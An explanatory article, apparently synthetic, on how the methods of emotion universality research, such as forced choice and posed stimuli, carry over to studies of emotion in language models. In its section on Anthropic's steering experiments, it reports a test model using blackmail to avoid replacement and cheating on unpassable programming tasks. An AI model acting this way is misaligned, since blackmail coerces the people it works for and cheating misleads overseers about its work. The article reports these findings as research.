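# Methodological errors from emotion universality research in studies of emotion in language models

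## What the emotion universality studies did, and how language models are tested for emotion

In the late 1960s the American psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues began showing people in different countries photographs of faces and asking which emotion each face showed. Most people in the United States, Brazil and Japan gave the same answers. People in the New Guinea highlands who had had very little contact with the outside world did too, though less consistently. Ekman took this as evidence for the universality thesis, the claim that certain facial expressions signal the same emotions in every culture. Textbooks still teach the thesis, but critics have argued for more than thirty years that much of the agreement came from the studies' methods, and the two sides still disagree.

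Researchers now ask similar questions about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some test whether a model can tell what a person feels, and others test whether it has something like emotions of its own. Their tests often follow the older design, in which the subject sees a face or reads a story made to depict one emotion, chooses from a short list of emotion words, and is scored on picking the expected one. If a word list can make people more likely to agree, it can have the same effect on a model.

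### The 1969 study

Ekman (1993) recalled in *Facial Expression and Emotion* that when he began studying the face in 1965, most psychologists thought it a poor and culture-bound source of information about emotion. He had largely agreed, but he wrote in *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (1992) that his own results forced him to give up the idea that people learn what an expression means and that the meaning varies with culture. The emotion theorist Silvan Tomkins was almost alone in disagreeing with the prevailing view at the start. He persuaded Ekman to study the face and helped him design the first cross-cultural studies. Tomkins was giving the same help to the psychologist Carroll Izard, and told neither man about the other. Ekman later counted the two sets of results as independent replications, which slightly overstates their independence, since Tomkins had advised both teams on method.

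The photographs showed actors whom Tomkins had asked to pose emotions. *Facial Expressions* (Ekman, 1999) describes how Ekman's group scored the muscle movements in hundreds of these poses and kept the ones that fitted a description, written beforehand, of how each emotion should look. Izard instead showed many photographs to American students and kept those the students agreed on. A posed stimulus is a face, story or image that someone makes on instruction to show a named emotion.

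Ekman, Richard Sorenson and Wallace Friesen published their results in *Science* in 1969. Each respondent looked at a photograph and picked one emotion word from a short translated list. This format is called forced choice, as opposed to free response, in which respondents supply their own words. The team tested Americans, Brazilians, Japanese, the Sadong of Borneo and two groups of Fore, a people of the New Guinea highlands. They tested one Fore group in Pidgin, the regional trade language, and the other in Fore. The samples included only 15 Sadong and 32 Fore adults, and these Fore had more contact with Westerners than those Ekman tested later.

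The percentages below come from *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, a university textbook chapter that reproduces the original table. Each percentage is a matching score, the share of respondents who gave the answer the researchers predicted. Where a cell names an emotion, respondents chose that word more often than the predicted one.

| Face shown | United States | Brazil | Japan | Fore, in Pidgin | Fore, in Fore | Sadong |
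|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 97 | 97 | 87 | 99 | 82 | 92 |
| Fear | 88 | 77 | 71 | 46 | 54 | 40 |
| Disgust or contempt | 82 | 86 | 82 | 29 | 44 | sadness, 26 |
| Anger | 69 | 82 | 63 | 56 | 50 | 64 |
| Surprise | 91 | 82 | 87 | 38 | fear, 45 | 36 |
| Sadness | 73 | 82 | 74 | 55 | anger, 56 | 52 |

Random guessing among six words would score about 17 percent. Every score in the first three columns is far above that. In the other three columns, scores are very high for happiness but uneven for the other emotions. The predicted word was not the most common choice in three of the 18 cells in those columns, and more than half of the Fore who answered in their own language called the sad faces angry.

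### The 1971 study, step by step

Americans, Brazilians and Japanese could have agreed so highly because they had learned the expressions from one another, or from the same films and magazines. The anthropologist Ray Birdwhistell, who held that people learn facial expressions much as they learn a language, raised this objection as soon as Ekman showed him the findings. Only respondents who had never had such exposure could rule it out, so in 1967 Ekman went to the South Fore.

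By his account, most of them had met few or no outsiders, and they still used stone tools and had never seen a photograph, magazine, film or television. In *Constants across Cultures in the Face and Emotion*, Ekman and Friesen (1971) made the more cautious claim of "minimal exposure" to literate cultures. They tested 189 adults and 130 children.

A word list would not work because the Fore had no writing, and having a translator read out the same six words for every photograph would have strained anyone's memory and patience. Ekman wanted a task that people could answer without speaking, and he found one in a 1927 procedure that the psychologist Dashiell had used with children too young to read. The experimenter tells a story, and the respondent points to the picture that fits it.

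The test stories had to make sense to the Fore, so Ekman got the material for them from the Fore themselves. For each photograph, people invented a story to explain why the person looked that way. This was slow and difficult for the translator. Ekman then built the test stories from the themes that came up most often for each face.

Most of the stories are one sentence long. In the happiness story, the person's friends have come and he is happy. In the sadness story, his child has died and he feels very sad. In the anger story, he is angry and about to fight. In the surprise story, he is looking at something new and unexpected. The disgust story had two versions, in which he is looking at something he dislikes or something that smells bad. The fear story is much longer. A man is sitting alone in his house, with nobody else in the village and no knife, axe or bow within reach. A wild pig has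 been standing in the doorway for some minutes and will not leave, and he is afraid it will bite him. Four of the six stories contain the emotion word.

In the main study, the translator read a story aloud and each adult chose among three photographs, one of which showed the predicted expression. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The researchers varied the two wrong faces, so a story could have several scores. Adults chose the predicted face 86% to 100% of the time for the happiness story, 82% to 87% for anger, and 69% to 87% for sadness. They chose it 77% and 89% of the time for the two disgust stories, and 65% and 71% for the surprise story.

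Which wrong faces were offered mattered most for fear. When the options didn't include a surprised face, 64% to 87% of adults who heard a fear story picked the fearful face. When they did, the figure fell to 52%, 48% and 28% in different sets, the last of which is below chance. Ekman reported this as the one exception to the overall pattern, a failure to tell fear and surprise apart. But adults seem to have confused the two less when the story was about surprise. Of the 31 who heard that story with a fearful face among the wrong options, 71% still chose the surprised face.

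Children chose between two photographs and scored from 76% to 100%. The textbook chapter remarks that they seemed to do better than the adults and treats this as support for an evolutionary account, but the comparison isn't fair. Guessing between two faces gives the right answer half the time, and the table of children's results has no set that offered a surprised face with the fear story, the combination adults found hardest.

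Ekman also asked some of the Fore to show how their faces would look if they were the person in the story. Americans who watched the videotapes could identify the emotions, again except for fear and surprise. Unlike the other studies, Friesen's measured facial movements and involved no matching task. He filmed Japanese and American students with a hidden camera while they watched unpleasant films of surgery and accidents. When the students watched alone, the two groups made nearly the same facial movements at the same moments. With a scientist in a white coat in the room, the Japanese students covered negative expressions with smiles more than the Americans did. Ekman and Friesen attributed the difference to display rules, which are each culture's norms about who may show which emotion to whom.

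The Advanced Research Projects Agency, the research arm of the US Defense Department, funded the project. In his final report to the agency, *Cross-Cultural Communication Through Nonverbal Behavior* (1972), Ekman declared the matter "conclusively settled". He suggested teaching the expressions to military personnel who dealt with foreigners. Later retellings overstated some of the details. In *A Half-Century Assessment of the Study of Culture and Emotion* (2022), Matsumoto and Wilson, who defend the findings, describe the New Guinea participants as people who "had never seen westerners before", a stronger claim than Ekman and Friesen had made.

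### Two theories of what an emotion is

The universality thesis is about facial expressions, while basic emotion theory makes the larger claim that a few emotions are evolved kinds, each with its own typical expression. In Ekman's 1992 version, emotions such as fear, anger and disgust are separate states that evolved because they prepared our ancestors to deal quickly with recurring problems such as danger, loss or rivals. Each emotion is a family of related states with a common theme. For example, he and Friesen had catalogued more than sixty anger expressions, all with lowered and drawn-together brows, a raised upper eyelid and tightened lips. In this account, the theme is a product of evolution, and most of the variation comes from learning and circumstance. Ekman listed nine marks of a basic emotion: a distinctive universal signal, presence in other primates, distinctive physiology, common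 kinds of triggering event, coherence among responses, quick onset, short duration, automatic appraisal of the situation, and unbidden occurrence. He left out subjective feeling because too little was known about how it relates to the rest. He also acknowledged that a universal expression would not by itself prove an evolved one, since people everywhere might learn it in childhood.

According to psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the brain regulates the body and predicts what will happen next by drawing on past experience, including emotion concepts learned from other people. Suppose someone's heart is pounding after a colleague's remark. If their brain uses the concept of anger to make sense of the sensation and the situation, and prepares the body accordingly, the result is an instance of anger. On this view, the anger did not exist before the brain applied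 the concept. An angry person may scowl, smile, weep or sit still, so no single facial configuration is *the* expression of anger. People looking at a face also use their own concepts to construct the emotion they see in it. The theory is compatible with agreement across cultures about valence (how pleasant a state is) and arousal (how activated it is).

Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, reject the compromise in which basic emotion theory explains the bodily states and constructed emotion explains the feelings. They argue that it misrepresents their theory, and that the two approaches are irreconcilable because they rest on different assumptions and need different methods of evaluation. If they are right, a test that assumes six separate emotions can't decide between the two theories.

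### The dispute over method

The dispute over method peaked in 1994, when the psychologist James Russell reviewed the cross-cultural studies in *Is there universal recognition of emotion from facial expression?* He questioned their ecological validity (whether the task resembles how people meet faces in life), their convergent validity (whether different methods give the same answer) and their internal validity (whether the procedure itself could have produced the result). He singled out forced choice, preselected photographs of posed expressions, and within-subject design, in which each person judges the whole set of faces and so can compare them and rule out answers already used.

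Ekman and Izard both published replies within the year. In a 1999 chapter, Ekman answered the complaint about word lists by arguing that if the words had nothing to do with the faces, respondents would have disagreed with one another, as they would if asked to match faces with nonsense syllables. He also pointed to free-response studies that had found similar results. He answered the charge that his team had unwittingly led the Fore to the right answers by citing a study of the Dani, another isolated people, in what is now the Indonesian part of New Guinea. The anthropologist Karl Heider, who had studied the Dani for years, and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch thought Ekman was wrong. Heider learned the procedure from him, used it with the Dani to try to refute him, and got nearly identical results.

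The Dani study is good evidence that Ekman's own hopes didn't influence the data, but much weaker evidence that the task itself didn't produce the agreement, because Heider and Rosch used the same task. The nonsense-syllable argument also proves less than Ekman needed, since it rules out only the idea that faces and emotion words have no connection. Russell accepted that they have some connection. He wrote in 1995 that the amount of universality lies between 0% and 100%, excluding both ends. Ekman thought this was the wrong way to put the question, and preferred to say that some aspects of expression are universal and others cultural.

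The universality studies had no agreed standard for what would refute universality. In 1993 Ekman asked for a case in which 70% of one cultural group saw one emotion in a picture and a similar share of another group saw a different one. In 1999, writing about 21 literate countries, he asked only that majorities in two groups choose different emotions, and said this had never happened. The Fore in the 1969 study were not part of that comparison. If they had been, the 56% who called the sad faces angry would have met the 1999 standard but not the 1993 one.

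For about three decades after 1975, nobody published a new test of the universality thesis in a small-scale society. Since 2008, several teams have published tests among peoples including the Himba of Namibia, the Hadza of Tanzania and the Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea. Many of these studies gave respondents more freedom in how to answer.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. The starting text, called the prompt, contains the question, any story or scenario, and often instructions that a chatbot's user never sees. The software usually picks tokens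 partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

To get from the prompt to the probabilities, the model computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each token. Activations are the closest thing a model has to the brain activity that a neuroscientist might record, but a researcher with access to the model can read all of them exactly and can also change them.

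In pretraining, a language model processes an enormous amount of text, most of it by human writers. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal settings so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) says this should involve emotion because an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, and a model needs some representation of the difference to predict messages well. In post-training, the developer then trains the model to play a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says developers cannot specify how the character should behave in every situation, and that the model may fill the gaps with patterns of human behaviour from pretraining, including emotional ones.

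Pretraining gives good reason to expect a language model to contain emotion concepts, meaning knowledge of what words like "anger" cover. A system can have that knowledge without being angry, just as a doctor can know about measles without having it. An emotion-like state is a condition of the system itself that serves some of the functions an emotion serves in a person. The term leaves open whether the system feels anything. Pretraining also makes a model almost the opposite kind of respondent from the South Fore. Ekman went to New Guinea to find people who had not seen Western depictions of emotion, and a model's training text is full of them.

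### Three ways of testing a model for emotion

The simplest studies test whether a model can recognise emotion in people. A researcher might give the model a message such as "My brother moved out this morning and I still set a place for him at dinner", then ask which emotion the writer feels, with the options anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The model scores a point if its answer matches the key, which usually comes from whoever wrote the message or from people who labelled it. Models that accept images can take the same test with a photograph of a face, which makes the task almost identical to the one used in 1969. A high score is evidence about the model's emotion concepts and how well they match those of the people who made the key, but it is not evidence that the model has emotions.

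Questionnaire studies try to measure the model's own state. A researcher can paste into a prompt a psychological scale on which people rate statements about themselves, such as "I feel nervous", from 1 for "not at all" to 5 for "extremely". The researcher then adds up the model's ratings, and might do this once with nothing before the questions and once after a description of a car crash. If the total is higher after the description, the researcher may report that the text made the model anxious. Another possible explanation is that the model continued the text as an anxious person would.

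Researchers also have to choose a readout, which is the rule that turns a model's output into a score. One researcher may let the model write freely and search its reply for a digit. Another may instead look up the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens "1" to "5". Two readouts can give different scores for the same model and question.

The third approach measures activations. Researchers use a probe, a simple measurement of the activations meant to detect one property, such as whether a passage is about fear. Anthropic's study of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 used emotion vectors for 171 emotion words. Each vector is a direction in the activations, obtained by averaging over texts that depict one named emotion. In one experiment, a user tells the model about having taken some Tylenol, a common painkiller, and asks for advice. The researchers varied only the dose and took their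 measurement just before the model's reply. As the dose rose towards life-threatening amounts, activity along the "afraid" vector increased and activity along the "calm" vector decreased. Emotional wording in the prompt cannot explain the change, since only the dose differed, and the model was not asked how it felt. The measurement does not show whose fear it tracks, if anyone's. It could be the model's representation of a situation that is frightening for the user.

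A correlation like this also can't show that the vector affects the model's behaviour. Researchers test that by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model is running and checking whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic tried this on an early, unreleased version of the same model in test scenarios where it played an email assistant. The assistant learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it used blackmail 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Anthropic concludes that such representations influence behaviour, but says this doesn't settle whether the model feels anything.

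Different as they are, these tests share most of their steps with the studies of people.

| Step | Study of people | Study of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent | Fore villagers, American students | One or more models |
| Earlier exposure | Films, magazines, contact with outsiders | Pretraining text, then post-training |
| Stimulus | Photograph of a posed face | Message, scenario or image |
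| Instructions | Story and question, read out by a translator | Prompt |
| Answer format | A word from a list, or one face out of three | A word or number from a list, or free text |
| Recording the answer | Experimenter notes the word or the pointing finger | Readout from the text or from token probabilities |
| Score | Matching score | Matching score or questionnaire total |
| Measurement without an answer | Facial movement, heart rate, skin resistance | Activations, by means of a probe |
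| Intervention | Stressful film | Upsetting text in the prompt, or steering |

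## Stating which claim about emotion the study will test

The 1969 study measured how often people in different places chose the same word for a photograph. It couldn't measure what the people in the photographs felt, because they were actors posing on request. Yet psychologists came to describe such studies as tests of emotion *recognition*, a word that suggests the observer has learned something true about the person in the picture. Researchers who test language models have inherited both the word and some confusion about what a high score means.

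### From agreement to accuracy

*Faking It Isn't Making It*, a critique of the pictures commonly used in face research, separates three questions that are easily conflated: what people's faces do when they have an emotion, whether observers can tell what a person feels, and what observers see in a face, whether or not they are right. Posed photographs can help answer only the third, because the poser has no felt emotion to compare with the pose or with the observer's answer.

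The usual way of selecting photographs hides the problem. As *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* points out, the makers of face databases label an expression as anger if most viewers call it angry. Later studies treat that label as the right answer, so anyone who disagrees gets the item wrong, even though nobody has asked the person in the photograph what they felt.

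*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) cites examples by two of its own five authors, Ralph Adolphs and Seth Pollak, who had published studies about "recognizing facial expressions of emotion" that used only posed photographs. The same assumption had reached commercial products. Microsoft promised on its website that its software would detect what a person in a video was feeling, and said that particular facial expressions communicate emotions universally. This turned a finding about the labels viewers choose into a claim about what someone feels.

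### Four criteria for reading a feeling from a face

Inferring from a scowl that a person is angry is an example of what Barrett and colleagues call reverse inference. It depends on the probability of anger given a scowl, P(anger | scowl). Studies that film people during emotional episodes usually estimate P(scowl | anger), the share of angry episodes in which people scowl. The two are easy to confuse, and a figure in the review has them reversed.

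The two probabilities can also be far apart. Suppose a man is angry in 50 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 45 of those 50. He also scowls in 5% of the other 950 moments, or about 48, perhaps because he is concentrating or the sun is in his eyes. He scowls 90% of the time when he is angry, but fewer than half of his scowls happen when he is angry.

Barrett and colleagues set four criteria that a facial configuration must meet before anyone calls it the expression of an emotion.

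- **Reliability:** the face appears when the emotion does, more often than chance would allow. Rates of 70% to 90% are strong evidence, 40% to 69% moderate and 20% to 39% weak. The review draws these cutoffs from writers on both sides of the dispute, including Ekman and Russell.
- **Specificity:** the face does not also appear with other states, such as confusion or indigestion.
- **Generalisability:** both results hold up in other studies and populations, including small, remote societies.
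- **Validity:** the person really is in the expected state.

The same criteria apply to observers. For them, reliability is how consistently people who see a scowl infer anger, which a matching score measures. The 97% of Americans who called the smiling faces happy in 1969 easily meet that criterion, but the figure is not evidence of how often happy people smile. Specificity also matters, because a respondent who calls every unpleasant face angry will get all the angry ones right. A study therefore also has to report how often people called other faces angry.

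Researchers have almost never tested validity, according to the review, and it is hard to see how they could meet its standard. Barrett and colleagues would prefer a measure of the person's state that does not depend on anyone's judgement, but they conclude that no such measure exists for any emotion category. In anger, for example, skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Most studies therefore use the person's own report, or the scientist's assumption that a spider, say, causes fear. Self-reports at least come from the person whose emotion is being studied, though people can fail to notice an emotion or lack words for it.

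### How often a felt emotion brings its expected face

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies that had measured both the emotion and the face. In studies that looked for the complete expression using the Facial Action Coding System, in which trained coders record each visible muscle movement, the expression accompanied the emotion at an average rate of 0.13, or about one time in eight. When they included partial expressions and other coding systems, the rate rose to 0.23. The average correlation between the intensity of the emotion people reported and the intensity of the predicted expression was 0.30. Disgust was most closely linked to its predicted expression, and surprise least. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces. By the cutoffs above, 0.23 is weak evidence and 0.13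 is below the range for weak evidence.

Defenders of basic emotion theory interpret the same numbers as support for their view. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) argues that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects in personality and social psychology. It also objects that Durán and Fernández-Dols left some studies out of their main analyses, such as studies of amusement from the analysis of happiness, and argues that including them would make the association larger.

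Both sides can be right, because they have different uses in mind. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions and facial expressions have some connection, which is often all a social psychologist wants to know. But it also means that differences in emotion account for only about 9% (0.30 squared) of the variation in expression, which is far too little to infer one person's feelings from one face.

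Basic emotion theorists have explanations for the missing expressions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* lists several, including display rules, attempts to control an emotion, differences in facial muscles and measurement error. Any of these could change the face without changing the emotion, but unless a study measures them separately, they can be used to explain away any result. In *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and look for the signal in the voice, gaze, posture and touch as well. They keep the idea of a distinctive signal but give up much of the case for testing it with photographs of faces.

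### Six claims about a language model

A model that labels other people's emotions, like a human observer, can match the expected labels without knowing what someone felt. Researchers also ask about the model's own workings, and answering those questions requires several further inferences.

| Claim about the model | Evidence it needs | Why it does not follow from the claim above it |
|---|---|---|
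| It predicts the labels observers give | Agreement with independent observers on items it has not met in training | |
| It infers what a person felt | Agreement with the person's own report, on text that does not state the emotion | Observers can agree with one another and be wrong about the person |
| It knows emotion concepts | Correct use of each concept across varied situations, including some where the usual cues mislead | A model can guess "sad" from a word such as "funeral" |
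| It uses representations of those concepts to produce behaviour | Changing the representation changes the behaviour, and comparable changes to unrelated representations do not | A model can contain knowledge that plays no part in the behaviour |
| It has a lasting emotion-like state | A condition that outlives the passage that caused it, belongs to the model's own character and affects unrelated tasks | A concept can influence one passage and then drop out |
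| It feels something | No agreed test exists | A state can do some of the work of an emotion whether or not anything feels it |

A study should name one of these claims in advance and say what result would count against it. "The model recognises sadness" is too vague, since it could mean any of the first three. A more specific claim is that the model's labels agree with writers' own labels at least as often as a human reader's do, which would be false if the human reader agreed with the writers more often.

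The claim that a model feels emotion needs separate treatment. A model's statement that it feels nervous is weak evidence, because its training text contains many people saying the same thing. Evidence against another claim in the table would not settle the question either. If researchers showed that a model has no lasting emotion-like state, someone could still argue that it has brief feelings, and no accepted experiment would prove them wrong.

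### What writers felt and what readers thought

*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that most datasets in this field contain only observers' labels. The study collected labels from both writers and readers of the same texts. In Britain and the United States, 1,000 people each described a recent event that had mattered to them emotionally and reported which emotions it had brought. For 500 of the stories, five other people labelled the writer's emotions from the text alone. Writers and readers could choose any number of labels from ten groups of positive words and ten groups of negative ones.

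The team scored readers and models against the writers' own labels using F1, which is 1 when the labels match exactly and falls with each label missed or wrongly added. A single human reader averaged 0.56 for negative emotions and 0.62 for positive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.64 and 0.49, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.63 and 0.56. Both models, which their makers have since replaced, therefore did better than a single reader on negative emotions and worse on positive ones.

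The readers' own scores matter more here because they show that a model could match a typical reader perfectly and still miss much of what writers said they felt. Readers chose nearly every emotion less often than writers did, with a few exceptions such as loneliness and guilt. Sun and colleagues also cite earlier work by Tak and Gratch, in which GPT-4 agreed more closely with observers than with the people who had lived through the events. GPT-4 would therefore have scored higher on a benchmark that used observers' answers as the key than on one that used the answers of the people themselves.

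But the way the team gathered the stories makes CAREBench a weaker test of inference than it looks. A chatbot interviewed each writer, and one of its standard questions was how the situation had made them feel. GPT-4o then assembled the replies into a story, staying close to the writer's words. Many stories may therefore state the emotion outright, so a reader or model only has to find that sentence. The team could check this by removing the reply to that question from every story and scoring both readers and models again.

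The writers' labels are also an indirect record of feeling. Writers relied on memory and picked the labels from a list, after answering questions about why the event mattered, how much control they had and who was responsible. Those questions could have changed how they saw the event. Still, if the claim is about what the writer felt, the writer's label is a better answer key than a reader's.

### Concepts and states in Claude

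Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 examines the model's own workings rather than other people's emotions. It introduces the term *functional emotions* for behaviour that resembles that of a person influenced by an emotion and that arises from the model's internal representations of emotion concepts. Anthropic says functional emotions may work quite differently from human emotions and do not imply subjective experience.

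The evidence that the model represents emotion concepts is strong. The emotion vectors respond to passages that fit the emotion, even in documents that were not used to make the vectors. Their arrangement also resembles the one psychologists find in people. The main direction along which the vectors differ has a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Anthropic does not find this resemblance surprising, and expects that much simpler language software might show a similar structure. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) uses the same method to compute vectors for 48 emotions and for mathematical concepts. Since the method also works for concepts that are not states, finding a vector for an emotion does not by itself show that the model is in that emotional state.

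Steering adds evidence that the model uses these concepts. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector more than tripled the blackmail rate, to 72%, and adding the same amount of the "calm" vector reduced it to zero. In programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly, the "desperate" vector made it cheat more often, sometimes with no trace of emotion in what it wrote.

However, the vectors track whichever emotion is most relevant to the words the model is about to produce, rather than one character's mood through a conversation. Anthropic wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply would express. The vectors' activity at the end of the message had almost no correlation (0.11) with their activity just before the reply. By contrast, Anthropic notes that a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

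The vectors also represent the emotions of speakers other than Claude's own character. Anthropic used dialogues between a human and an AI assistant to make one set of vectors for the human's emotions during the human's turns and another for the assistant's emotions during the assistant's turns. The two sets were very similar, and stayed similar when the team renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2".

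Anthropic then looked directly for a lasting state. The team generated dialogues that opened with a description of how a character felt, and trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions had been described, using activations from the character's turns. It tested the probe on dialogues not used in training, where random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the character did | Probe correct |
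|---|---|
| Expressed the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hid the emotion | 76% |
| Talked about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Wrote a story | 76% |
| Discussed other people | 83% |

Anthropic then ran the probe over a large collection of ordinary documents. Readings were very low overall, and the passages with the highest readings had little recognisable emotion. Anthropic suspects that the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The held-out dialogues couldn't expose this because they came from the same prompts and would have had the same quirks. The probe also did better when characters were discussing other people than when they were expressing their own emotion, which fits that explanation. In the 2019 review's terms, the probe was reliable on the generated dialogues but did not generalise.

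Success on ordinary documents would still not have shown that the model was in an emotional state. Each dialogue had begun by describing the character's emotion, and activations could carry that description forward without the model being in the state described. The failure also does not prove that no lasting state exists. Anthropic suggests that such a state could take a more complicated form than this kind of probe can detect. It could also lie in the stored results from earlier tokens, which the model retrieves when relevant through a mechanism called attention.

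### Whether the difference matters

The blog essay *The Concept Is Not the State* accepts Anthropic's data but rejects the term "functional emotions". It argues from Barrett's theory of constructed emotion that any system trained on human writing should learn emotion concepts. In its view, researchers who begin with 171 emotion words and end with 171 vectors have rediscovered their own word list. The essay compares this with a familiar mistake in brain research. A scientist shows people pictures meant to be frightening, sees activity in the amygdala, a brain region often linked with fear, and reports fear without finding out whether anyone was afraid. The essay holds that activity along the "desperate" vector during a desperate email likewise shows only that desperation is relevant to the text.

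The essay's theory makes it hard to distinguish human emotion from what happens in a model, as the essay partly admits. If people also build emotions on the spot out of concepts, a model that does so looks more like a person, and the short duration of each activation is no reason to deny that it has emotions. But the essay overstates the similarity when it calls the match between the two processes exact, because in Barrett's theory the concept makes sense of sensations from the body, and a model has none. This difference is a better constructionist reason for not applying the word "emotion" to models than the essay's objection to word lists.

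Anthropic had already granted much of the objection, but it adds that the distinction between representing an emotion and having one as people do may not matter for understanding what a model does. The model works by playing the part of the Assistant, so whatever it uses to portray a desperate character can also affect how the Assistant handles a company's email. Anthropic also doubts that it is fair to require emotional states to persist in a system that can look up earlier text whenever it needs to.

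Anthropic is probably right when the goal is to predict the next few sentences. A developer who wants a warning before a model cheats can monitor the "desperate" vector without deciding whether it is a concept or a state. The two accounts can lead to different predictions over a longer conversation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cites a definition by Adolphs and Andler that leaves feeling aside and treats an emotion as a central state with systematic links to perception, thought, behaviour and other internal states. Such a state should affect tasks unrelated to its cause.

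Researchers could test whether the Assistant character has a lasting emotional state by telling it, early in a conversation, that its developer is about to retire it. Much later, they would give it an unrelated programming task on which it could cheat. In a second conversation, the same news would be about another system, and in a third, the Assistant would get equally important good news about itself. If the model only activates the concepts that the current text calls for, it should cheat at about the same rate in all three. If it cheats more after the bad news about the Assistant than in either of the other conversations, that would be evidence of such a state.

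## Choosing the answer format

After settling on a claim, a researcher must also choose what form the answers may take. In the earlier example, a message comes from someone who still sets a place at dinner for a brother who has moved out. If readers must label it with one of the six usual emotion words, almost all will pick sadness because nothing else on the list comes close, and the matching score will be near 100%. If they can use their own words, one might write "lonely", another "wistful", and another "hasn't got used to it yet", and researchers would then have to argue over which answers count as sadness.

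Psychologists have mostly asked participants to choose from a list of answers. Betz, Hoemann and Barrett (2019) point out in *Words Are a Context for Mental Inference* that 162 of the 168 effect sizes in an important 2002 meta-analysis of emotion perception came from forced-choice tasks.

### How a list produces agreement

In 1993 Russell showed people a photograph that Matsumoto and Ekman had published as an expression of anger, and varied the list of words they could choose from. Most people chose contempt from one list, disgust from another, and frustration from a third. When the list included both anger and frustration, an average of only 12.5% chose anger. Any one of these lists, used alone, would have produced a majority that looked like evidence of recognition. The contempt result can't be explained as a near match for anger, as the frustration result might be, because Ekman counts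 contempt as a separate emotion.

People who are free to say anything often don't name an emotion. Betz and colleagues cite studies in which respondents said that a face was "looking", or that the person had hurt themselves. When respondents have to choose from a list of emotion words, those who would have given such answers must pick an emotion instead. Their choice also depends on which emotions the researcher put on the list. In a study by Carroll and Russell, people called scowling faces determined or puzzled when the accompanying story was about determination or puzzlement rather than anger.

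A list also lets people use elimination to work out an answer they don't know. *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions* (Russell, 2015) describes experiments by Russell, DiGirolamo and Nelson in which children and adults first matched several standard faces with standard emotion words. They then saw a new kind of face, and the list included "pax", a word the researchers had made up. Both age groups chose "pax" for the new face. They can't have recognised a made-up emotion, but they had already used the other words for other faces, so "pax" was left over.

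In five studies with 120 children aged 2 to 10, Russell's group found that elimination can contaminate free answers too. The children saw a nonsense face among other faces and had to point to the person who felt a named emotion. After only two trials, they used that emotion's name for the nonsense face when asked to label it in their own words. Children also accepted the same face as fear and as jealousy. A study that uses both formats should therefore ask the open question first.

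A language model can use elimination across trials only if the earlier trials are in its context. Researchers can prevent this by putting each item in a fresh conversation, rather than pasting thirty items into one prompt to save money. Elimination within a single item is harder to prevent, because a model that can't identify what a message expresses can still find the answer by ruling out five of the six words.

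Barrett's group is most interested in the last effect of a list. They think reading the word "anger" calls up what a person knows about anger, which changes how the face looks to them. Part of their evidence comes from semantic satiation, in which people repeat a word until it briefly loses its meaning. Betz and colleagues cite experiments in which people became worse at matching faces after doing this with an emotion word. Choosing by elimination can't explain that result. The comparable effect in a language model is simpler to describe because the list is part of the prompt.

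### What someone who knows very little can score

Researchers usually compare a matching score with chance, which is 17% when there are six words to choose from. Chance is a weak baseline because, as Russell remarks, nobody predicts that people interpret faces at random. He thinks people everywhere can read valence and arousal from a face, but infer the specific emotion from other information, usually the context. He has since conceded that context can override the face even for valence. A short calculation shows how well someone could score on a standard test using only valence and arousal.

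A respondent who can only tell whether a face is pleasant or unpleasant can score twice the chance level when choosing among happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. If surprise counts as unpleasant, happiness is the only pleasant option, so the respondent gets every happy face right. For the other faces, the respondent guesses among five words and is right one time in five. If the six emotions are equally common, the happy faces add one sixth to the score and the correct guesses add another sixth, for a total of 33%.

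Now suppose the respondent can also tell that only sadness is low in arousal. The respondent then gets every happy and sad face right, which is two sixths of the items. The remaining four emotions make up the other four sixths, and a guess among four words is right a quarter of the time, which adds one more sixth for a total of 50%.

The expected score equals the number of groups the respondent can tell apart, divided by the number of words. Each group contributes one sixth whatever its size, because a larger group has more items but a proportionally lower chance of guessing each one correctly. Counting surprise as pleasant therefore leaves the score at 33%, because there are still two groups.

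In the 1969 results, the Fore who answered in Pidgin averaged 54% across the six faces, slightly more than someone would score by recognizing only happy and sad and guessing among the other four. The Americans averaged 83%, the expected score for someone who can't tell two of the emotions apart but recognizes the other four.

Averages can also mislead in the other direction. A respondent with only three groups would get 100% for happiness, 100% for sadness and 25% for each of the others. The Fore scored 99% for happiness but 55% for sadness, and their 56% for anger and 46% for fear are well above 25%. So they weren't using that rule, and they probably saw something in the angry and fearful faces beyond unpleasantness. A study should therefore report the full table of which words went with which items, because the same average can come from knowing three emotions perfectly or six imperfectly.

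### The same stimuli with and without words

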